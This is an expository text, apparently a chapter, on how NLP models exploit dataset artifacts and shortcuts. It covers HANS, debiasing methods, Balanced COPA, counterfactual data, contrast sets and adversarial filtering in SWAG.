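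The *lexical overlap heuristic* is to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise, in any order. Given the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor", it correctly accepts "The actor paid the doctor" but also wrongly accepts "The doctor paid the actor".

Under the *subsequence heuristic*, a sentence follows from the premise if its words appear there as one unbroken stretch. This correctly allows the inference from "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" to "Tourists helped the lawyer". But it also allows the inference from "The doctor near the actor danced" to "The actor danced", although the doctor danced in the premise.

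A model using the *constituent heuristic* labels a sentence as entailed if it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause. "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted" entails "The judges shouted", because people can only know what is true. But "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept", even though it contains that clause.

McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence patterns for each heuristic, five where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 questions from each pattern. They merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment", so guessing gets 50%. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, where it scored 84%, and then tested it on their own questions. The table also shows how many MNLI training questions support or contradict each heuristic. These counts overlap because every case of the constituent heuristic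 is also a case of the other two.

| Heuristic | BERT where it is right | BERT where it is wrong | Supporting questions in MNLI | Contradicting questions in MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% | 1,004 | 58 |

Scores of 4% and 16% mean that BERT almost always answered "entailment". A model that was guessing at random would score around 50% in both columns. When the second sentence only swapped the two people, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", BERT got none right. People also find these sentences harder than MNLI's, but crowd workers did about equally well on both kinds of pair, getting 75% of the entailments and 77% of the non-entailments right. Linguists got 97% overall.

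BERT probably had the grammatical ability it needed, since earlier work had found it good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the training questions, which did little to train BERT to use this ability. Even the 261 questions that contradict the overlap heuristic are weak evidence against it. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could learn a special rule for negation and otherwise keep the heuristic.

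However, HANS does not show that BERT got its 84% on MNLI for the wrong reasons. Only about 2,400 of MNLI's 393,000 training questions (0.6%) have a hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise. If the test questions are similar, the strict heuristics can hardly affect the score. A looser version, in which more shared words make "entailment" more likely, could affect many more questions, but HANS does not measure how many.

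MNLI scores are also very poor predictors of how a model will do on HANS. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same data, varying only random details of the training. The runs all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores on the HANS questions with swapped people ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

### Adding questions that break the shortcut

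The simplest remedy is to train the model on questions where the shortcut fails. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 questions built from the HANS patterns, about 8% of the size of MNLI's training set, and BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on every part of HANS. Its MNLI score rose from 84.1% to 84.4%.

BERT could have achieved this by memorising the patterns, so the researchers trained it again with some of them left out. It still got every question with swapped people right when there were none in its training data. But when they left out the passive sentences that are entailments and kept the ones that are not, its accuracy on the missing kind fell from 100% to 0%. It had apparently learned another shortcut, that a passive premise means "non-entailment". On a separate collection of comparisons, such as whether the cat is nastier than the dog, the extra training raised accuracy on non-entailments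 from 28% to 73% for short sentences and from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### Training against a known cue

Writing questions that break a cue, or rewriting a dataset to balance it, takes a lot of work. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, instead changed how a model learns from existing questions. Their simplest method first trains a small model on the cue alone. For HANS, its inputs included the share of the hypothesis's words that appear in the premise. The main model then trains on the usual questions, each weighted by one minus the probability that the cue-only model assigns to the right answer, so questions that the cue-only model answers correctly with high confidence hardly count.

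A *product of experts* combines the two models more closely:

1. Train the cue-only model b, then freeze it.
2. For each training question x, multiply the probabilities that the main model p and the cue-only model b give to each answer y, and rescale them to add up to one:

q(y|x) = p(y|x) · b(y|x) / Σ p(y′|x) · b(y′|x)

3. Adjust only the main model, so that the combined prediction q gives the right answer a higher probability.
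4. After training, drop b and use p alone.

Suppose the two sentences share all their words, so b gives "entailment" a probability of 90%. For simplicity, assume there are only two possible answers and the main model starts at 50% for each. The combined prediction is then 90% for entailment. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. If entailment is right, the loss is 0.11, compared with 0.69 for the main model alone. If entailment is wrong, the loss is 2.30, and the main model has to give "non-entailment" 90% just to bring the combined prediction back to 50%. The main model therefore learns most from the questions where the cue misleads, and gains little from learning the cue.

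There is also a theoretical argument for multiplying. Suppose that, among questions with the same answer, the cue is independent of everything else in the question. Bayes' rule then gives

p(y|x) ∝ p(y|rest of the question) · p(y|cue) / p(y)

If the answers are equally common, p(y) makes no difference. b already supplies the part that depends on the cue, so the main model does best by supplying the part that depends on the rest.

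The independence assumption often fails. Clark and colleagues planted an artificial cue in MNLI, along with a second marker that showed when the cue was unreliable. When it was unreliable, the main model overcorrected, giving the cue's answer an average probability of 22.5% instead of the 33% expected if it had ignored the cue. Letting the model learn how much weight to give b on each question solved this problem but helped little on HANS, where accuracy rose only from 62.4% to 64.0%. The plain product reached 67.9%, and the simpler method of reweighting questions reached 69.2%.

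These gains usually come with a lower score on the ordinary test. The product of experts lowered BERT's MNLI score from 84.2% to 83.0%. Some loss is unavoidable if the cue helps on MNLI. But the method also keeps the main model from learning much from questions that the cue-only model gets right, and it might have learned other things from them. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, reduced the model's confidence on such questions instead of nearly ignoring them. Their model gained 7 points on HANS and kept its ordinary score.

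*Group-robust training* starts from groups of questions instead of a cue-only model. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided MNLI into six groups by the right answer and by whether a negation word such as "never" was present. Only 1,521 of their 206,175 training questions were entailments with a negation, so a model could get nearly all of these wrong without much effect on its average. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all questions. Group-robust training chooses the model's adjustable values θ to minimise the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

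min over θ of max over g of (average loss on group g)

At first the method barely helped. A large network can learn its training questions almost perfectly, including those in the smallest group, so no group does badly in training even if one does badly on new questions. The method worked only when the researchers stopped training early. Accuracy on the worst group then rose from 66.0% to 77.7%, and average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%. These scores are from MNLI's own test questions and concern negation, so we can't tell from them whether the method would help with the word overlap in HANS.

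### Cues that nobody has named

All of these methods need someone to identify the cue first, either to build the cue-only model or to divide the questions into groups. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, tried to avoid this by using a very small language model as b, because they expected a weak model to learn mainly the cues. Their small model had 4 million adjustable values, compared with BERT's 110 million, and was trained on the same questions.

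The model did learn the known cues. On HANS it got 99.8% of entailments and 0.4% of non-entailments right, almost exactly what the overlap heuristic would score. The team also examined 1,000 training questions that the model got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, it had labeled a hypothesis containing a negation word "contradiction", and in another 43%, it had labeled sentences with many words in common "entailment".

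With this model as b, BERT's accuracy on the HANS non-entailments rose from 26.7% to 56.4%, but its accuracy on the entailments fell from 98.1% to 81.1%. Part of the change is that BERT became less likely to answer "entailment" in general. Overall, HANS accuracy rose by about 6 points, and the MNLI score fell by 3 points. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) reports a better result from a related method. Averaging its scores over the six parts of HANS gives a rise from 63% to 73%, though accuracy on the subsequence non-entailments reached only 26%.

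*Just Train Twice* (2021) uses a similar idea for group-robust training, giving extra weight to the questions that a first model got wrong. It reports that this achieves much of the benefit of group-robust training without group labels for the training questions. *UNMASK* (2026) searches for cues automatically and then applies a product of experts.

| Method, applied to BERT | Cue named in advance? | HANS | MNLI |
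|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting questions | Yes | 62.4% → 69.2% | 84.2% → 83.5% |
| Product of experts | Yes | 62.4% → 67.9% | 84.2% → 83.0% |
| Product of experts with a small language model | No | 62.4% → 68.8% | 84.5% → 81.4% |
| Product of experts with automatically found cues | No | 52.4% → 63.8% | 84.6% → 83.7% |
| Adding 30,000 questions like those in HANS | Yes | 55% → 100% | 84.1% → 84.4% |

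BERT's starting scores range from 52.4% to 62.4%, a spread about as large as the methods' gains. *UNMASK* produced the largest gain of the four methods that add no questions, but its final score is only slightly higher than BERT's starting score in two of the other experiments. BERT's HANS results vary so much between runs that small differences between these methods mean little. The four methods reduce the use of overlap, but none comes close to what the added questions achieved.

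### Large language models and the old cues

SNLI and MNLI still contain their artifacts, and new datasets continue to have similar ones. *SEA-NLI* (2026) tests its dataset about Southeast Asian cultures with a rule that considers only how many words the sentences share. The rule scored 57% on F1, a measure similar to accuracy, before the makers filtered the questions. It still scored 54% on the normal version of the final dataset and 40% on the hard version.

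Some newer language models still tend to answer "entailment" when the words match. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B got 98.9% of the HANS entailments right but only 42.3% of the non-entailments. The latter score is much better than BERT's 12% in 2019, but still worse than guessing. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports an overall score of 52.3% for the even smaller Gemma 3 1B, which is less informative because a score near 50% could come from either the overlap heuristic or guessing. Both models are tiny by current standards, so their scores are little evidence of how the strongest models would do.

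Replacing the sentences with a representation of their meaning may not remove the problem. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) describes models trained only on diagrams showing who did what to whom. They predicted "entailment" on HANS even more often than models trained on text. The diagrams for "The judge and the president advised the scientist" and "The scientist advised the judge" have many parts in common, so the models may have learned to rely on shared parts instead of shared words.

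*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) ran a different partial-input test on larger models, deleting all the nouns from the questions and measuring how much of each model's above-chance performance remained. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI, kept 72%, getting about 73% of MNLI questions right without the nouns, compared with 87.8% with them. The table also includes RTE, an older and smaller dataset, and ANLI, for which workers tried to write hypotheses that a then-current model would get wrong. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced ANLI, reports that hypothesis-only models do poorly on it.

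| Share of above-chance performance kept without nouns | MNLI | RTE | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72% | 19% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 48% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 37% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 17% | 23% |

On MNLI, the large language models depended on the nouns more than RoBERTa did, as one would expect if RoBERTa had learned artifacts during fine-tuning. On RTE, however, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept more of their performance than RoBERTa did, so larger models are not always worse at answering damaged questions. As with the damaged Winograd sentences, the larger models may be guessing what is missing or remembering the original questions.

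The scoring matters here too. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent MNLI answer 65% of the time, up from 38%. It kept only 22% of its above-chance performance by plain accuracy, but 49%, the figure in the table, by a score that corrects for a general preference for one answer. A similar preference probably hid some of the models' knowledge in the zero-shot Winograd test. Even the corrected figures measure only what these models can do without nouns. A model that can answer without part of a question may still use that part when it is there, as Srikanth and Rudinger's experiment showed for premises.

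## Cause-and-effect and argument questions

In 2019, BERT came within three points of untrained people on a test about arguments. When two researchers balanced the cue words in the test, BERT's score fell to chance. Later that year, another team balanced the cue words in the training questions for a test about causes and effects, and BERT did almost as well as before.

### The missing step in an argument

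"It is raining, so you should take an umbrella" relies on the unstated assumption that it's bad to get wet. Such an assumption is a *warrant*. Each question in the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT), from 2018, gives a claim, a reason for it and two candidate warrants, and asks which warrant makes the reason support the claim:

- Claim: Google is not a harmful monopoly.
- Reason: People are free to use another search engine.
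- Warrant 1: Other search engines do not redirect to Google.
- Warrant 2: All other search engines redirect to Google.

Warrant 1 is right. Under warrant 2, people would end up on Google whatever they chose, so the reason would support the opposite claim. Every wrong warrant in ARCT was written to have this effect.

The task looked hard. In a public contest in 2018, only one entrant got above 60%. Yet Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, fine-tuned BERT on just 1,210 questions and got 77% in the best of 20 runs, against 79.8% for untrained people. They did not believe that BERT knew enough about monopolies and search engines to do this, so they looked for cues in the warrants. They defined three measures for a word:

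- Its *applicability* is the number of questions in which it appears in one warrant but not the other.
- Its *productivity* is the share of those questions in which the warrant containing the word is right.
- Its *coverage* is its applicability divided by the total number of questions.

The strongest single cue was "not", with 64% coverage and 61% productivity. A program that picks the warrant with "not" whenever only one has it, and otherwise guesses, would score 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or 57%. On the test questions alone, productivity was 52%, and the same rule would score between 51% and 52%. "Not" therefore explains very little of the 77% by itself. But Niven and Kao found many other cues, including "is", "do" and "cannot", and BERT seemed to depend on "not" less than simpler models did. It had apparently learned to combine several weak cues.

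They then ran partial-input tests, training BERT with parts of the argument missing.

| What BERT read | Median of 20 runs | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 71.2% | 77.0% |
| Warrants only | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| Reason and warrants | 57.4% | 75.0% |
| Claim and warrants | 50.3% | 73.2% |

In the best runs, BERT scored 71% when given only the warrants. Adding the reason raised the score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. Niven and Kao add these up to 77% and conclude that cues account for BERT's entire performance. The sum is not very convincing, because it compares the luckiest runs and the two gains might not add together. Adding either sentence also lowered the median score.

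Their other experiment is much stronger. They added a second version of each question with the opposite claim but the same reason and the same two warrants. When the claim is "Google is a harmful monopoly", warrant 2 becomes the right answer. Every warrant is now right once and wrong once, so favoring certain warrants can't raise a model's score. BERT's best score on this test was 53%, and its median was about 50%. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension".

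That conclusion applies to a BERT trained on the original questions, where the cues worked. A score of 50% means that BERT usually picked the same warrant for both twins. It would also do this if it partly understood the argument but missed the "not" in the claim. When Niven and Kao also trained BERT on mirrored questions, it scored above chance. They attribute this to patterns linking claims to warrants, which mirroring does not remove. In the Google twins, for example, the right warrant has a "not" exactly when the claim does.

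### Balanced COPA

The Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA), from 2011, has 1,000 questions about everyday causes and effects. One gives the premise "The man broke his toe" and asks whether the cause was that he got a hole in his sock or that he dropped a hammer on his foot. Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, trained RoBERTa on the alternatives without the premise, and it got 59.6% right. Using Niven and Kao's measures, they found that the word "a" appeared in only one of the two alternatives in 21% of questions (its coverage), and that alternative was correct in 57.5% of those cases (its productivity). "The" had a productivity of only 39%, so it is a cue for the other alternative.

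Negating the premise would not work here, because the opposite of an event rarely has the other alternative as its cause. Five people instead wrote a new premise for each of the 500 training questions, to make the wrong alternative right:

- The stain came out of the shirt. Cause: *I bleached the shirt*, not *I patched the shirt*.
- The shirt did not have a hole anymore. Cause: *I patched the shirt*, not *I bleached the shirt*.

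The original and new questions together make up Balanced COPA. The majority answer from crowd workers was right on all 100 sampled original questions and on 97 of 100 from the balanced set. The workers agreed less on the balanced questions, some of which are tricky. In one pair, the premises differ only in whether the speaker received "a package" or "someone's package", and taking it to the post office is the more likely result only in the second case.

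The researchers then split the 500 original test questions into 190 "easy" ones, which RoBERTa had answered correctly without the premise in all three runs, and 310 "hard" ones.

| Model | Training questions | All | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Original | 76.5% | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT | Balanced | 74.5% | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa | Original | 87.7% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| RoBERTa | Balanced | 89.0% | 88.9% | 89.0% |

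With balanced training, BERT lost its advantage on the easy questions but did no worse on the hard ones. Kavumba and colleagues conclude that BERT uses cues when they are available and can learn the task "to a certain degree" when they are not. The evidence supports this, but it doesn't show that balancing taught BERT much more about causes, because the gain of 2.5 points on the hard questions is no larger than the variation between runs. Balanced COPA also has twice as many training questions as the original, and when BERT was trained on a half-sized version, a gap of four points remained between easy and hard questions.

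RoBERTa's original gap of 6.3 points may exist because the easy questions are easier even without the cues. An older program that estimated causes from word patterns in a large collection of text had the same gap, and it had never trained on COPA, so it could not have learned the cues there.

BERT still did well after balancing on COPA, but not on ARCT. Kavumba and colleagues suggest that COPA is less demanding, since association is enough to answer many of its questions. The older program scored 71.4% overall, only three points below BERT with balanced training. They also point out that BERT is bad at detecting negation, which distinguishes the ARCT twins. The experiments also differed. Niven and Kao's main experiment left the cues in the training questions and balanced the test, whereas Kavumba's team balanced the training questions and left the test alone. Only the COPA training therefore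 encouraged BERT to learn something other than the cues.

Balanced training may not need many new questions. In *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons* (Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2021), the model trains briefly on ordinary questions and is then tested on a few balanced ones. Its errors on the test are used to adjust the parameters it had before the brief training. Repeating this many times should produce starting parameters from which ordinary training leads to good results on balanced questions. With 450 original questions and 100 balanced ones, RoBERTa scored 92.6% on the easy test questions and 89.7% on the hard ones, compared with 90.0% and 88.1% after training on all of Balanced COPA.

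### Similarity between the premise and the answer

Balanced COPA removes cues in the alternatives, but a model can also choose an alternative by its similarity to the premise. Han and Wang (2021) found in *Doing Good or Doing Right?* that a program that measured only similarity of meaning scored 66.8% on COPA, close to BERT's average of 69.5% in their runs.

They tried to exploit this by offering the premise as a third answer. People would not choose it, because an event can't be its own cause or effect, but nothing is more similar to the premise. As a control, they instead used a random sentence from the test. They also wrote a new test, BCOPA-CE, in which one alternative is a cause of the premise and the other is an effect. If the premise is "The accident was my fault", the alternatives are "I was absent-minded" and "I felt guilty". Each premise is used in two questions, one about its cause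 and one about its effect, so a model that doesn't distinguish between the questions will score 50%.

| Model | Ordinary COPA | Random third answer | Premise as third answer | BCOPA-CE | BCOPA-CE after balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.5% | 59.3% | 11.6% | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| RoBERTa | 86.3% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 73.0% | 69.2% |
| ALBERT | 88.0% | 86.7% | 71.9% | 80.5% | 71.4% |
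| DeBERTa | 91.6% | 90.8% | 77.9% | 72.3% | 69.8% |

BERT's 11.6% is striking, but the test was slightly unfair because the premise was never an option in training, so BERT had no chance to learn to reject it. BCOPA-CE is a better test because all its answers are ordinary sentences. BERT's score there implies that it hardly distinguished causes from effects. The other models did distinguish them, but less well than their COPA scores suggest.

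Training on Balanced COPA lowered all four scores on BCOPA-CE and made every model except DeBERTa more vulnerable to the repeated premise. Han and Wang suspect that the models had more opportunity to learn similarity as a cue because Balanced COPA uses each pair of alternatives twice to balance a different cue.

Their remedy uses the fact that if a COPA question asks for a cause, usually neither alternative is a good effect. The model should therefore have no preference when it gets the same sentences with the opposite question. They added a penalty for having one:

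loss = (1 − λ) × (loss on the real question) + λ × (z₀ − z₁)²

Here z₀ and z₁ are the model's scores for the two alternatives under the opposite question, and λ is 0.01. The penalty raised RoBERTa's score on BCOPA-CE from 73.0% to 83.9%. It also raised the ordinary score from 86.3% to 87.7%, whereas most methods for removing a cue from the entailment models lowered their accuracy somewhat on the usual test.

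### Four common-sense tests compared

RoBERTa also did far better than BERT on the mirrored version of ARCT. In *Shortcutted Commonsense*, Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa on that version, PIQA (which asks for the better way to do a practical task), the harder questions from the school science quiz ARC, and CommonsenseQA. They then hid part of each question. They also attacked each model with a program that replaces words with near-synonyms until the model answers wrongly or the program runs out of acceptable changes.

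| Test | Guessing | Whole question | Part hidden | After word swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored ARCT | 50% | 83.1% | 78.5% (no reason) | 47.6% |
| PIQA | 50% | 79.5% | 73.5% (no task) | 30.6% |
| ARC | 25% | 43.5% | 24.5% (no question) | 15.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 73.8% | 21.8% (no question) | 53.6% |

The team considers the first three tests problematic and CommonsenseQA the soundest. A RoBERTa model trained on CommonsenseQA also did fairly well on the others without further training, scoring 68.7% on PIQA and 62.7% on ARCT. A RoBERTa model trained on PIQA scored only 23.0% on ARC, slightly worse than guessing.

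But the team could not find the shortcuts. In the mirrored ARCT, the productivity of "not" was exactly 50%, and no word in the other tests was a strong enough cue to explain the results. Memorisation did not explain them either. About 13% of the PIQA questions overlapped with text the models had probably trained on, and removing those questions lowered RoBERTa's score by less than a point. The researchers infer that the models use more complicated cues.

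This is possible. Matching a "not" in the claim with one in the warrant would be a simple example. But as with the damaged Winograd sentences, a good score may not require a cue. Someone who sees only the claim that Google is not a harmful monopoly can tell that "Other search engines do not redirect to Google" supports it better than the alternative. In PIQA, people may be able to spot bad advice without knowing the task it is meant for. Branco and colleagues mention this possibility but reject it without testing people.

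The word swaps are even weaker evidence. The attacking program searches for wording that makes the model fail, so even a score below chance doesn't mean that the model relied on a cue. In one ARC question, changing "ability" to "capacity" in a wrong option made RoBERTa choose it. That is clearly a flaw, but RoBERTa's largest proportional drop was on ARC, where it had scored no better than chance when given only the answers.

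### Training on edited questions

The mirrored ARCT and Balanced COPA both use a more general remedy, editing a question just enough to change its answer. Levesque's twin sentences were an earlier example. Researchers call the edited questions *counterfactually augmented data* when used for training and *contrast sets* when used for testing.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit film reviews and SNLI questions so that the correct label changed, without making unnecessary edits. One negative review included the phrase "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave the film 3 stars out of 10. The edited, positive version replaces "worst" with "wildest" and gives the film 8. For each SNLI question, workers edited the premise twice, once to produce each of the other two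 answers, and did the same with the hypothesis. An edit took four or five minutes, and the project cost $10,778 for about 2,400 edited reviews and 9,000 edited sentence pairs.

A simple word-based classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews correctly classified 80% of original reviews but only 51% of edited ones. It had learned to associate "horror" with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones. The workers who edited the reviews to reverse their sentiment had no reason to change those words, so in the combined data the words appeared equally often in positive and negative reviews. Trained on both original and edited reviews, the classifier stopped relying on those words and correctly classified 84% of the originals and 87% of the edited reviews.

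The edits had a similar effect on SNLI. BERT trained on 8,300 questions, most of them edited, correctly answered 64.6% of the questions with rewritten premises. It got 44.6% when trained on the same number of unedited questions, and 54.3% when trained on 500,000 of them. Training on the mostly edited set lowered its score on the original test by about four points.

Those edited test questions came from the same project as the edited training questions, so results on them are weak evidence of performance on new data. For reviews, the benefit did carry over to new data. Compared with training on an equal number of unedited reviews, the edits raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

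Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 counterfactually augmented entailment questions and tested it on MNLI. It did no better than when trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI questions, and it did worse on questions designed to expose the link between negation and "contradiction". One reason may be that the edited questions repeat most of their wording, with only about 70% as many different four-word sequences as the ordinary ones.

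Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give a deeper reason. Suppose a question contains a cue and several features that matter to the answer. An edit changes the answer by changing one of those features, but leaves the cue alone. In the combined data, the cue appears equally often with either answer, so a simple model learns to ignore it. The model also learns to ignore any relevant feature that the editors left alone. If every edit changes "eating" to "drinking", a model can learn to look only at verbs and miss a change from "two children" to "three children".

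They prove this for a linear model, one that adds up weighted features, in a case where the cue and the features that matter are equally informative. Let s be the share of the useful signal carried by the features that editors change. When the cue later stops predicting the answer, training with edits gives a larger error than ordinary training if

s < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.77

In this model, the edits are sure to help only if they cover over three quarters of what matters. Real questions are more complicated, but RoBERTa behaved similarly. After training on edits that only inserted words, it got 79.3% of new insertions right, compared with 74.9% after ordinary training. On edits that added or removed a negation, it got 55.0%, compared with 69.3% after ordinary training.

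The edits also introduced artifacts. Workers often used "not" to create a contradiction, so the word predicted "contradiction" even better than in the original SNLI. Edited data improved results on MNLI only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training questions. Larger ordinary datasets kept adding variety, while the workers mostly repeated the same kinds of edit.

Whether edits are worth paying for depends on how much they cost compared with new questions. *More Bang for Your Buck* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020) found clear gains on yes-or-no reading questions if an edit costs 60% as much as a new question. But Joshi and He cite a study that found edits and new questions cost about the same.

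Machines can now write the edits more cheaply than people can. *COFFEQA* (2026) describes a shift from human editors to specially trained programs and then to prompted language models. Larger changes may also work better than small ones. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) let a model rewrite film reviews more freely, and in some settings training on the results worked better than training on human edits. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that edits written by language models generally made classifiers more robust in every language on one of its two datasets. These results are promising, but cheaper edits help with Joshi and He's problem only if they are also more varied. Some researchers also doubt that anyone could, or should, balance away every cue.

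### Testing on edited questions

Edits need less variety to be useful in a test, since they only have to expose a mistake. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts, usually the dataset's creators, to edit test questions from ten datasets. In one question, about how often Tom drinks, the passage calls him "a dissolute alcoholic", so "every other night" is a likely answer. In the edited passage he "keeps very healthy habits", and the same answer is unlikely.

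The experts usually took one to three minutes per edit, so 1,000 edits would take 17 to 50 hours. They didn't check which edits fooled a model, to avoid building a test around one model's weaknesses. A model is *consistent* on a contrast set if it gets the original question and all its edited versions right.

| Dataset | Task | Original | Edited | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Judging film reviews | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
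| BoolQ | Yes-or-no reading questions | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| DROP | Reading with arithmetic | 79.9% | 54.2% | 39.0% |
| English UD | Finding what a phrase belongs to | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

The DROP scores for original and edited questions are F1 scores. The edited questions were not much harder for people. The researchers tested one another on four datasets, and their scores were 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited questions.

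On IMDb, as with the Winograd pairs, random mistakes could explain the score. They would give a consistency of 0.938 × 0.842, or 79%, close to the observed 77.8%. The grammar results are different. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". Random mistakes would give a consistency of about 30%, well above the actual 17.3%. The program usually attached the last phrase to the same word in both sentences, whatever the phrase was.

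A contrast set can reveal a model's errors, but passing one doesn't show that the model has learned the intended rule. The model may pass because nobody thought of the edit that would have exposed its shortcut. For example, models did well on COPA until Han and Wang asked them for both the cause and the effect.

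## Choosing how a scene continues

Gardner's experts edited finished test questions by hand. Another approach is to keep cues out while building the test, mostly with a program. Researchers developed it for tests that ask which ending fits a story or scene, after they found that when people write wrong endings on purpose, the wording reveals which endings are wrong.

### The Story Cloze test

For the 2016 Story Cloze test, crowd workers read the first four sentences of a five-sentence story and wrote two new endings, one right and one wrong. In one story, John acts silly to impress a girl at work, she tells him to grow up, and he confesses that he wanted her to like him. The right ending is "The girl found this charming, and gave him a second chance." The wrong one is "John was happy about being rejected."

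The makers had the same person write both endings, so that differences between writers could not reveal the answer, and they required each ending to sound sensible by itself. Nine simple programs scored roughly at chance, and nobody published a score above 60% for about a year.

Schwartz, Sap and colleagues then reached 72.4% accuracy in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (2017) with a simple classifier that was given the endings without the stories. It used only the length of each ending, short sequences of letters, and word patterns in which labels such as "noun" replaced most of the content words. Right endings were slightly longer, averaging 8.75 words against 8.47, and had more pronouns and exclamation marks, while wrong endings had more negative words, such as "hates". Earlier studies had also found fewer pronouns and more negative words in deceptive writing,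 so being asked to write something false may change a person's style.

The team also tried a language model that did read the stories. Choosing the ending that the model found more probable after the story gave only 55%, because some endings are more probable than others after any story. They corrected for this by choosing the ending with the higher value of

p(ending | story) / p(ending)

A language model that chose the ending whose probability the story raised most was right 67.7% of the time. Adding the model's probabilities to the style classifier gave 75.2% accuracy, a record at the time.

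### SWAG and adversarial filtering

People can leave traces in the wrong endings they write, so *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) used a machine to write them instead. The test has 113,000 questions based on video captions. In one question, a woman on stage takes a seat at the piano. The right ending, taken from the real next caption, is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". In a wrong ending, she "sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll".

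Machines leave traces too, so the team generated far more endings than they needed and selected the least conspicuous ones. They called this *adversarial filtering*:

1. A language model trained on captions writes 1,023 endings for each scene, and nine of them become the first set of wrong endings.
2. The program splits the scenes at random and trains a classifier on 80% of them to tell real endings from generated ones.
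3. In the other 20%, it looks for generated endings that the classifier rates below the real one. It replaces two of these per scene with generated endings that the classifier rates higher.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with a new split each time, until the classifier stops getting worse.

Crowd workers then compared the real ending with five of the surviving wrong ones, and the team dropped any wrong ending that a worker called gibberish or liked best.

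The final classifier combined four small models that looked at features such as length, word choice and the order of common words. The team deliberately limited it to style. Riding a horse "using a hose" is unlikely in any scene, but the team didn't count this as an artifact to remove because recognizing it takes knowledge about the world. The classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to close to chance.

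The best program scored 59.2%, and people scored 88%. A program given only the endings scored about 43%, compared with 25% for guessing. The team warned that subtle artifacts probably remained.

### How BERT got past the filter

Within months, BERT scored over 86% on SWAG. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how. BERT needed only 64 training questions to beat the previous best program, which had used all 73,000, but BERT needed about 16,000 to come close to human scores. They also trained and tested BERT on damaged questions.

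| What BERT read | Accuracy on SWAG |
|---|---|
| Scene and endings | 86.7% |
| Endings only | 74.8% |
| Endings only, with their words in random order | 60.4% |
| Random guessing | 25% |

Even when given only the endings, with their words scrambled, BERT did slightly better than the earlier program had done with the whole question. Some of this could be common sense, since a few endings are absurd in any scene, and the absurdity may be clear just from a word list that includes both "horse" and "hose".

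The next experiment gives clearer evidence that style mattered. The researchers ran adversarial filtering again with BERT as the classifier. With endings from SWAG's language model, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%. With endings from GPT, a newer model, it fell below 30%. The original filter had therefore failed partly because its classifiers were too weak to detect the cues that BERT could. SWAG's language model also wrote so unlike a person that, even with a better classifier, the filter would have had no endings to choose that could pass as human.

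### HellaSwag

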